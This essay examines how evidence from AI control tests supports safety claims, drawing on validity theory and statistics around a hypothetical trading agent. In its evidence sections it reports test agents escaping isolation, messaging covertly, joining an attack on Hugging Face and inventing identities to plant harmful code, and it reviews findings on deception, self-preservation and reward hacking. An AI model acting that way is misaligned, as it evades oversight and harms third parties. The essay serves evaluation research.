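# How Far Evidence from One AI Control Test Supports Claims about Other Properties

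## How a test result becomes a safety claim

An AI control test is a test of any measure meant to limit, supervise or stop what an AI system does. A company might check that a software assistant cannot send money without a manager's approval, or order an AI program to stop halfway through a job and see whether the work ends. Developers, buyers and regulators use the results to argue that a system is safe enough for some purpose. The argument usually goes beyond what was tested, because the testers tried one measure under one set of conditions but want to know how the whole system will behave later, when other people use it.

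Researchers often worry about that gap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the literatures of AI ethics and AI safety, and finds that their most common theme is that the authority of safety claims must come from evidence. This theme appears in 74.65% of the ethics papers and 76.09% of the safety papers. Governments have also begun to recommend control tests. In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate advanced AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to test their control measures before deploying them, and to "red-team" them by deliberately attacking them to find weak points.

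### Agents, models, harnesses and guardrails

A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces text. By itself it can do little else. An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it act, for example by searching maintenance records, preparing an order or changing a setting. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which connects the model to files, accounts and tools and determines which actions the agent can take. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists five components from recent proposals: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. It also notes that no definition is widely accepted.

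In a control test, most of the controls are in the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires a harness to supply four things: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; an interface to tools; some management of what information reaches the model; and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The model writes out a proposed action, the harness either carries it out or blocks it, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the parts they assemble beforehand, such as the instructions and the list of tools. But a harness keeps reassembling those parts while it runs, so *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses one term for both. Testers also use "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs and grades the tests.

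A guardrail is a check outside the model that blocks, alters or escalates certain outputs or actions. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists permission gates, output filters, sandboxes (closed-off environments where a mistake can do little damage) and monitors that watch a whole sequence of actions. Some guardrails only block an action, while others return it for revision. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), each guardrail inspects the agent's plan and returns a pass or fail with a list of faults. If any guardrail fails the plan, the agent receives the combined list, revises the plan and tries again.

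"The agent passed" can mean several things. An agent evaluation tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. If the harness changes, the system is no longer the one that was tested, even if the model is the same. In a worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the system is defined as a particular combination of model version, scaffold and permission set. A company's coding agent loses its right to merge code whenever that combination changes, until the company validates the new one. Without such a rule, a safeguard may go into service with permissions and components it was never tested with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this among the ways control can weaken while the model's capabilities stay the same.

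### Mechanism, propensity and outcome

In this invented example, a firm runs a trading agent. Staff send it 300 requests that its permissions forbid, and it refuses all of them. It then trades real money for 21 days and gains 6%. In one drill, a supervisor tells it to stop, and it stops within 40 seconds. The firm tells its clients that the agent is "under control".

That phrase conflates different kinds of facts. Some are about whether a blocking mechanism works. For example, an engineer can find out whether a rule in the harness rejects every order above a set size without knowing anything about the model's inclinations.

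A propensity is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. This differs from ability, since a model that can complete a task may seldom attempt it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the two also need different yardsticks. On the usual statistical model, more ability always raises the chance of success, whereas a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. They imagine an agent with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless agent goes for the long shot, an over-cautious one takes the $10, and both do worse than they could. In symbols, the chance of success is

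$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the band that the task calls for, $a$ sets how steeply success falls away at the edges, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function running from 0 to 1, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The trading firm should find this uncomfortable, because an agent so cautious that it refused everything would also score 300 out of 300.

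Test results can sometimes support claims about propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that a tendency they had estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But they chose easy questions, so that lack of skill would not affect the answers, and used models whose tendencies they had deliberately shifted in one direction or the other. They consider ordinary propensity scores cruder, because a single number changes with the mix of situations in the test and may not distinguish a tendency from a refusal mechanism.

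The firm's 300 refusals may have come from the model declining each time, or from a guardrail blocking the action each time after the model agreed. The count alone cannot distinguish these cases, but people who write safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) have to treat them differently. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes control arguments from intrinsic arguments. A control argument rests on design or configuration controls that keep the system within its authorised capabilities, while an intrinsic argument rests on the model's own behaviour, such as refusal.

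An outcome is what happened. Anthropic uses the term for the state of the environment at the end of a trial, regardless of what the agent reports. If a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a system in use, outcomes also include profits (such as the invented firm's 6% gain), losses, broken rules and harm to third parties.

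A 2026 evaluation shows the difference between what agents tend to do, what safeguards would stop, and what harm results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that its test agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 out of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project and invented false identities to get the change accepted. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the evaluation deliberately allowed internet access and ran with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that catch hacking-related activity) switched off. The 10 runs are therefore evidence of a propensity under those conditions. They don't show whether a closed network or an active classifier would have stopped the agents, since neither was in place. A human maintainer refused the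 code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm, so judging the agents' tendencies by the damage would have greatly understated them.

### From the record to the decision

The firm must take four steps to get from 300 refusals to letting the agent trade for clients, though people often state them as one. It must record the result, generalise to cases that nobody tried, claim that the system has a property (a feature such as refusing unauthorised requests), and then decide to let the agent trade.

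Even the record can be wrong. Ng and colleagues distinguish hard evidence, such as a database snapshot, which an independent program can check, from soft evidence, such as a closing message that the task is done, which is only as reliable as the model's own account. They collected 31 uncontested cases in which an AI system reported success after a result that was broken, partial, invented or harmful. For the trading firm, a broker's statement showing no further orders is stronger evidence that the agent has stopped than a message from the agent saying so.

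Suppose the record is sound, and the firm extends it to forbidden requests that nobody sent. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) raises an old problem from the philosophy of induction here, which is that the same observations fit rival descriptions equally well. The agent may refuse forbidden requests in general, only those worded like the ones in the test, or anything that contains certain terms. All these descriptions fit the 300 refusals, but they predict different responses to the next request in unfamiliar wording. Another 300 requests from the same template might not help to choose between them. Tests of ability have a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance depends so heavily on the particular examples and prompt that evaluators can hardly prove with high confidence that a system is unable to do some dangerous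 task.

Sometimes the untested condition is the presence of other agents. In July 2026, during internal security tests at OpenAI, agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the episode is weak evidence about ordinary products. It does seem to support Homeland Security Newswire's narrower conclusion that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together.

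An accurate record is most easily used to make an unsupported claim at the next step, from a regularity to a property. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars as an example. Companies that test these cars on California's public roads have reported their mileage to the state, along with each "disengagement", an occasion when the automated system hands over or a human takes over. If a reader ranked the companies' safety by these figures, the ranking would lack support even if every count were correct, because the companies choose their own vehicles, routes and conditions, and these affect the rate as well as the quality of the driving. The overclaim would be the reader's alone, since California's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each permit holder's activity and does not offer them as a comparison. Raw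 crash counts have a similar problem because a bigger fleet has more chances to crash. Dividing by distance helps. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver against human benchmarks, but they add that the comparison still depends on how well the benchmark matches the roads and conditions.

Vendors of legal-research software also overclaimed. They advertised their tools as free of hallucination, meaning free of invented or false statements, on the grounds that the tools retrieve documents before answering. A preregistered evaluation, which Reynolds cites, later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had drawn a conclusion about the tools' outputs from how the tools worked, without measuring those outputs.

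A decision to deploy also depends on matters that test results don't cover, such as the expected savings and how much error the organisation will tolerate. The US agencies leave this judgement to senior leadership, who should be satisfied with the level of risk before training runs, evaluations or deployments start or resume. More serious potential harms require stronger evidence. Google DeepMind's safety case claimed that its model could not scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims while deceiving its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects, among other things, that the company relied almost exclusively on behavioural tests and never argued that this one type of evidence was adequate for so serious a claim.

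It is tempting to check each of these steps on its own and then join them up. Reynolds has a compact statement of why that can fail:

$$Warr(C_1) \wedge Warr(C_2) \not\Rightarrow Warr(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, and $Warr$ means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its stated use. Good evidence for each inference is not enough to justify using the conclusion of the first as a premise of the second. For example, a benchmark may support a claim about how a base model answers legal questions, and a law firm's study may support a claim about memos that its lawyers have reviewed, without the benchmark supplying any premise that the study needs. Likewise, if the trading firm had sent its 300 requests to one version of the agent and traded for 21 days with another, both results would still hold, but they could not be combined into one chain of inference.

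### Five claims in one phrase

A usable claim specifies which system has which property, under what conditions and to what degree. "Under control" specifies almost none of this. The firm's statement to its clients amounts to five claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

1. The agent cannot exceed its permissions. This is about a mechanism. One forbidden order that got through would refute it, whether or not anyone lost money.
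2. Its permitted trades obey its mandate and market rules. The mandate is the client's or firm's own statement of what the agent may buy and sell, and how much risk it may take. An order can be well within the agent's technical permissions and still break the mandate or the law, so the claim concerns the content of the trades.
3. Its strategy will go on making money. This is a forecast of outcomes and has no direct connection with obedience. A disobedient agent may profit, and an obedient one may lose everything it is allowed to lose.
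4. It can be stopped completely and in time. This too is about a mechanism, but one that extends past the agent itself. If an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out. Nor is it the claim about permissions in other words: Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, treats setting an agent's limits and proving that an operator can withdraw access mid-task as separate questions.
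5. It does not try to get round its limits. This is about a propensity. An agent might try every day and fail every day, in which case the claim about permissions would be true and this one false.

The US agencies' guidance helps somewhat to separate the claim about permissions from the claim about trying. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that "SI" stands for super intelligence, which a recent executive order tells federal agencies to say instead of artificial intelligence.) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the guidance's examples include unauthorised financial transactions. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor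 an attacker directed it. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the trading agent reads, and the agent makes a forbidden trade as a result, the claim about permissions is false, but the trade is no evidence that the agent looks for ways around its limits.

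## The validity standards a safety claim has to meet

Each of the trading firm's five claims needs its own evidence. Psychologists have long argued about how to decide what a test result is evidence for, a subject they call validity. Several professional bodies in educational and psychological testing treat validity as a property of an interpretation of the result rather than of the test itself. The firm's 300 refusals may be good evidence that the agent refuses requests worded like those in the test, but poor evidence that it never looks for ways around its limits.

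### From predicting grades to measuring constructs

One way to check a test is to see whether it predicts something that matters. For example, universities can see whether scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, predict students' later grades. But grades also depend on how teachers mark, so a good prediction doesn't prove that the SAT measures intelligence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) traces how psychologists responded to this problem.

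In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to test claims about constructs, which are attributes such as intelligence that nobody can observe directly. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a map of its expected relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour. For example, an AI agent with a tendency to evade oversight might be expected to behave worse when cues suggested that nobody was watching, in more than one kind of task. A test of that tendency gains support when its results match these expectations. Cronbach and Meehl concluded, in a line that Salaudeen and colleagues quote, that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

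Four years later Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this into arithmetic. Measures of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent evidence), and should agree less with measures of other constructs (discriminant evidence). To check both, a tester measures several constructs by several methods and compares the correlations. Suppose a laboratory scores many agents on two properties, refusing unauthorised requests ($R$) and stopping when told to ($S$), and measures each by a written quiz ($q$) and by an exercise in a sandbox ($x$). If $r$ is the correlation between two sets of scores, the laboratory hopes that $r(R_q, R_x)$ is high and that

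$$r(R_q, R_x) > r(R_q, S_x) \quad \text{and} \quad r(R_q, R_x) > r(R_q, S_q)$$

If the second inequality fails, the two quizzes agree with each other more closely than the two measures of refusal do. The scores then probably reflect something about quizzes more than refusal.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) and found failures of this kind. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Scores on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, also correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who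 is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

Their results for refusal add to the suspicion that the trading firm's perfect score may reflect over-caution. Models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on benchmarks of over-refusal, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests. In other areas of safety, benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate.

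Samuel Messick later described two general ways a test can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test misses part of what it should measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores are affected by something the test isn't meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies both ideas to experiments on whether AI helps people work better. A trial may measure only the part of the work that the model makes easier, or its graders may reward fluent, wordy answers that show no gain in skill.

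The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Each new use therefore needs its own justification. If the trading firm collected its 300 refusals to find bugs and now shows them to clients to reassure them, it has to justify the second use separately. Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure in which the tester writes out the chain of inferences from the score to the decision, then looks for evidence for each inference, especially the doubtful ones.

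Some psychometricians disagree. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if and only if it measures the attribute in question, which requires that differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. They treat questions about how scores are used as separate from validity. Salaudeen and colleagues reject this view as too narrow for AI, where people use scores to make decisions. The causal question is still useful for the trading firm, which does not know what caused its 300 refusals.

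### Five kinds of validity in one agent test

Salaudeen and colleagues sort validity into five kinds. Messick had grouped them all under construct validity, but Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate, following two of his critics, Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen. The trading firm's permissions test can illustrate each kind.

Content validity is the degree to which the test items cover everything the claim covers. If all 300 requests asked for orders that were too large, the firm has no evidence about requests to move money between accounts or to buy banned securities.

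Criterion validity is how closely scores agree with an outside standard that people already trust. This standard may be available at the time of the test (concurrent validity) or only later (predictive validity). For example, the firm could check whether versions of the agent that refused more requests in testing submitted fewer forbidden orders in the following quarter.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. If a firm calls its agent cautious because the agent refused requests in a test, the firm has to rule out other explanations for the refusals, such as a guardrail that blocked every request or a model that recognised the test.

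External validity is the degree to which a result holds under conditions other than those tested. For example, an agent may refuse a forbidden request from a staff member but accept the same request from another AI agent.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a test result. Suppose the firm responds to the perfect score by removing the manager who approves large orders. Acting on the result has then raised the risk the test measured, even if the score was accurate.

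### Why "safe" has no answer key

Criterion validity is especially hard to establish for safety. A university can check an admissions test against students' later grades, but nobody has a list of agents whose true safety is known. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) left criterion validity out of their review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, because they found no gold-standard measure for properties such as strategic deception. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have been shown to have criterion validity themselves, so comparing a new test with an existing benchmark doesn't help much either.

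Waiting for accidents would be a slow and unreliable way to judge safety. Serious accidents are rare, so a safe agent and an unsafe one may both have clean records for years. Supervisors and guardrails also catch errors before they do harm, which hides differences between agents. Safety depends on the use as well, so an agent that is safe managing $1,000 with a daily review may be unsafe managing a pension fund.

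The firm can avoid part of the problem by limiting its claim to whether forbidden orders go through. The broker's records provide a criterion for that claim, while the firm has no equivalent record of whether its agent is safe. The firm would then need a separate argument that preventing forbidden orders is enough for the wider claim its clients care about, and for some clients it won't be.

### The object, the claim and the evidence

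Salaudeen and colleagues' framework evaluates a test against a specific claim, so the same test can be adequate for one claim and inadequate for another. An evaluator first decides whether the object of the claim is a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as the share of forbidden orders refused), or a construct, which cannot (such as caution). The evaluator then states the claim explicitly, gathers evidence, and judges whether it supports the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same framework, reduces this to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

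The gap between the test and the claim determines how much evidence the evaluator needs. Content and external validity matter in every case. The other requirements depend on the object:

- If the claim is about the same thing that the test measured, content and external validity are the main concerns. Construct validity is trivially satisfied, because the evaluator isn't inferring a hidden attribute.
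- If the claim is about some other measurable thing, the evaluator also needs criterion validity, meaning evidence that the first measurement predicts the second. Without it, the argument has to pass through a construct. A firm might argue, for instance, that a good quiz score indicates caution and that caution will lead to refusals in live trading, and it would have to defend both steps.
- If the claim is about a construct, the evaluator needs construct validity, including convergent and discriminant evidence.

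They apply the framework to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. An early system based on GPT-4 scored 39%, and later models quickly did better. Salaudeen and colleagues examine three claims that someone might base on a high score.

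The narrowest claim is that AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. The test measures this ability directly, and the gap between experts' and non-experts' scores suggests that the questions require specialised knowledge. However, some subfields may have too few questions, and nobody has compared the scores with those on other multiple-choice science tests.

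A broader claim is that AI systems can answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields. GPQA has no questions on medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions. To support this claim, an evaluator would want evidence that GPQA scores predict results on real graduate examinations, but the benchmark's paper contains none.

The broadest claim is that AI systems have general reasoning ability. That ability is a construct, and a high score could come from either reasoning or memory. Salaudeen and colleagues would want high correlations with dedicated reasoning tests, a demonstration that the score reflects more than recall, and good performance on problems outside science, such as logic puzzles and legal arguments.

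Salaudeen and colleagues give a 2024 example of this stretch from score to ability, in which Anthropic presented GPQA as a proxy for graduate-level reasoning. In such cases the interpretation is at fault, and the score is still useful for the narrower claim. The stakes are regulatory as well as commercial, because Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so carry heavier obligations.

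### How often test makers supply the evidence

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing to 2,189. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. The reviewers recorded how each benchmark's authors defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

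Almost every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas. Most benchmarks (78.2%) defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Definitions were often contested in alignment benchmarks, for targets such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity.

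Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Test makers should:

1. define the phenomenon;
2. measure that phenomenon and nothing else;
3. choose items that represent the whole task;
4. acknowledge the limits of any reused data;
5. prepare for contamination, which happens when test items leak into a model's training data;
6. use statistics to compare models;
7. analyse the errors that models make;
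8. justify the benchmark's construct validity.

The second recommendation is easy to break without noticing. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required answers in a fixed format, and some models have trouble with the format itself. A permissions test could have the same flaw. If the agent has to send each order in a strict format and garbles the forbidden ones, a careless scorer may count the garbled orders as refusals.

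These figures don't describe control tests directly. Alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the sample, and the review left out tests that companies released without formal peer review. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article (an average kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the review shows that a test can be published at a leading conference without anyone having made the case for its validity.

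### The evidence on loss of control

Uuk and colleagues applied three of the five kinds of validity (construct, content and external) to research on whether AI systems could escape human control. They chose 19 mostly influential studies that together tested for eight properties. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all. Three authors independently rated each assessment on each kind of validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and the majority decided.

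They then added their own rules for combining the ratings. A finding with any "insufficient" rating was speculative. A finding with mostly "cautionary" ratings made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether the finding was evidence for or against it. Two or more "reasonable" ratings, with none "insufficient", made the property highly plausible or highly implausible. Another rule combined the findings for each property.

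| Property | Findings for | Findings against | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning autonomously) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training is scored) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
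| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Strategic deception had the broadest support, but most studies prompted or strongly steered the model towards deceiving. The evidence for self-preservation had a related weakness. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in invented crises where a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep its goal. A model that chose the harmful act may have been protecting itself, or it may have been solving the problem it was given or playing a role.

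The only finding to reach the "highly" level was a negative one, that models failed the situational awareness tests in Phuong and colleagues (2025). That study received a "reasonable" rating for both construct and content validity. No study received that rating for external validity, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties could responsibly achieve it. For example, a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can copy itself across the internet might let the system do it.

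"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues state that it does not mean the risk is unlikely. The review mostly concerned what models are capable of and set guardrails aside, so its judgements are not evidence about whether guardrails work. The search for studies ended in August 2025, so the review does not cover the 2026 incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments.

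The ratings also involved a good deal of judgement. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. Agreement beyond chance was low by Fleiss' kappa (0.24) but higher by Gwet's AC1 (0.67), which is less distorted by lopsided ratings. Nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring grades. When Uuk and colleagues considered how stricter and more lenient raters might have scored the studies, the verdict on situational awareness moved from highly implausible to weakly plausible, so it is too sensitive to the choice of raters to rely on heavily. The verdict on strategic deception stayed at least weakly plausible throughout.

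### Do standards for human traits fit software?

An engineer might object that psychologists developed these standards for people. Unlike a trait such as intelligence, a rule that blocks orders above a certain size has code that the engineer can read, run a million times and perhaps prove correct. Correlations between tests also require many test-takers who vary, but the trading firm has one agent, which its supplier may replace next month. Concepts borrowed from psychology can also mislead. Uuk and colleagues cite a warning by Summerfield and colleagues (2025) that researchers who study scheming may read human-like strategy into AI behaviour, much as some researchers in the 1970s read too much into apes' use of signs.

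Desai and colleagues ran into some of these difficulties. Campbell and Fiske's approach requires measuring every concept with every method, but AI benchmarks were not designed that way. The statistical model that Desai and colleagues used for individual test items assumes that each benchmark measures a single dimension, which may be false for safety concepts that depend on the task, the user and the setting. General ability may also raise scores on many benchmarks and make the concepts harder to tell apart.

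Cronbach and Meehl were writing about inferences, so the central standard doesn't depend on traits. A firm that tests 300 requests and then makes a claim about all requests is making an inference, whatever produced the refusals. Salaudeen and colleagues also don't require a construct where there isn't one. For the rule on order size, the firm needs to know whether its tests covered every route by which an order can reach the broker, and whether the live system runs the same rule with the same settings. The first is a question of content validity and the second of external validity, and an engineer can answer much of both by reading the code.

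The reply is convincing for the questions psychometricians ask, but less so for their statistics. Reading the harness code won't settle a claim about propensity, such as that the agent does not try to get round its limits. Correlations across dozens of other models may not help much with this one either. The firm would probably learn more from an experiment that changes one thing at a time. For example, it could switch off the guardrail in a sandbox, resend the same forbidden requests, and see whether the model still refuses.

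## What a passed test shows about the same property

The trading firm's narrowest claim is that its agent refuses forbidden requests, and the 300 refusals are evidence about exactly that. But a perfect score doesn't rule out failures that the firm happened not to see. Simple arithmetic shows how common such failures could be.

### What zero failures rule out

Suppose the agent lets a forbidden request through with a fixed probability $p$, and one outcome doesn't affect the next. The agent refuses a single request with probability $1-p$, so it refuses $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The firm doesn't know $p$, but it can rule out values so high that a clean run would have been very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a probability below 5%. The largest value that survives is the one at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

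$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$, the bound is roughly $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so $0.05^{1/n}$ is about $e^{-3/n}$, which is close to $1 - 3/n$.

With 300 clean refusals, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.99% on the failure rate, and the shortcut gives 1%. If people send the live agent 2,000 forbidden requests a year, about 20 could get through without contradicting the test. The firm's single clean shutdown drill is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. The shortcut fails here because it gives 300%. Five clean drills would lower the bound to 45%, and the firm would need 59 to get it below 5%.

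The test shows that any failure rate above 1% would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that the agent fails 1% of the time, or that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%. An engineer who has read the code may have good reason to expect a much lower rate, but that reason comes from the code rather than the test.

Testers can choose another confidence level by replacing 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this general form for small medical trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies it to software controllers trained by trial and error, and finds that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The example above needed 59 drills because it used 95% confidence.

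The same arithmetic gives the test's false-pass rate, which is the probability that a system lacking the property passes. Suppose the firm's clients will tolerate one failure in 1,000 forbidden requests. An agent that fails one in 200 has five times the tolerated failure rate, but it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 requests without a failure.

All this assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, warns against concluding from zero adverse events that a drug is harmless. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the trading firm's scorer spots only half of the forbidden orders that go through, the bound on the true failure rate doubles to about 2%.

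### What a clean sheet is worth when harm is rare

A bound of 1% may be adequate for a nuisance, but not for a harm that would be disastrous at one in 10,000. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind in such cases. Kaur compares two hypothetical models, one of which produces harmful output half as often as the other. The measure is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a clean result is if the model under test is the safer of the two than if it is the other.

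The worked example uses 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table gives Kaur's results for no observed harms and for one, converted from bits to ratios.

| Harm rate of the riskier model | Zero harms in 520 prompts | One harm in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | favours the safer model 13.7 to 1 | favours the safer model 6.8 to 1 |
| 1 in 200 | favours the safer model 3.7 to 1 | favours the safer model 1.8 to 1 |
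| 1 in 1,000 | favours the safer model 1.3 to 1 | favours the riskier model 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | favours the safer model 1.03 to 1 | favours the riskier model 1.95 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | favours the safer model 1.003 to 1 | favours the riskier model 1.99 to 1 |

Finding no harm is informative when harm is common, because it is surprising. If harm is rare, both models would probably give only harmless answers, so that result hardly distinguishes them. One observed harm and 519 or 520 harmless answers are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 1 in 750. At lower rates, the one harm is stronger evidence.

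Kaur also writes that at a harm rate of 1%, a test with no observed harms carries 1.4 times the evidence of a test with one. That is correct in bits, but both results are reassuring. The riskier model would produce about five harms in 520 prompts and the safer one between two and three, so one harm is fewer than expected from either. Kaur notes that the evidence from one harm changes direction here, but a reader who saw only the figure of 1.4 could easily miss it.

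Larger tests help only up to a point. For a test with no failures to favour the safer model by 10 to 1, it needs 458 prompts if the riskier model's failure rate is 1 in 100, but 46,049 if the rate is 1 in 10,000. If the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, because the rates for the worst harms are mostly unmeasured. But where a danger might be this rare, laboratories should stop building bigger benchmarks for it and look for another kind of evidence.

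The calculation is about rates, not whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. One reproduced example nearly proves that it can, but finding no examples in a test is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Near-copies and repeated attempts

The zero-failure bound treats every trial as a fresh, independent draw. Test requests seldom are. Suppose the firm's staff wrote 12 templates and filled in each one 25 times with different account names and sums. If the agent refuses one version of a template, it will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add little. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

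$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of requests per template, and $\rho$ measures how closely the outcomes within a template agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With $\rho = 0.1$, the 300 requests count as about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.3%. With $\rho = 1$, they count as only 12, and the agent could be failing 22% of the time. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends that any figure a laboratory publishes come from a statistical model that represents the clusters directly.

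Testers also have to say what they are counting. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses, but as Kaur points out, readers can't calculate it from the card.

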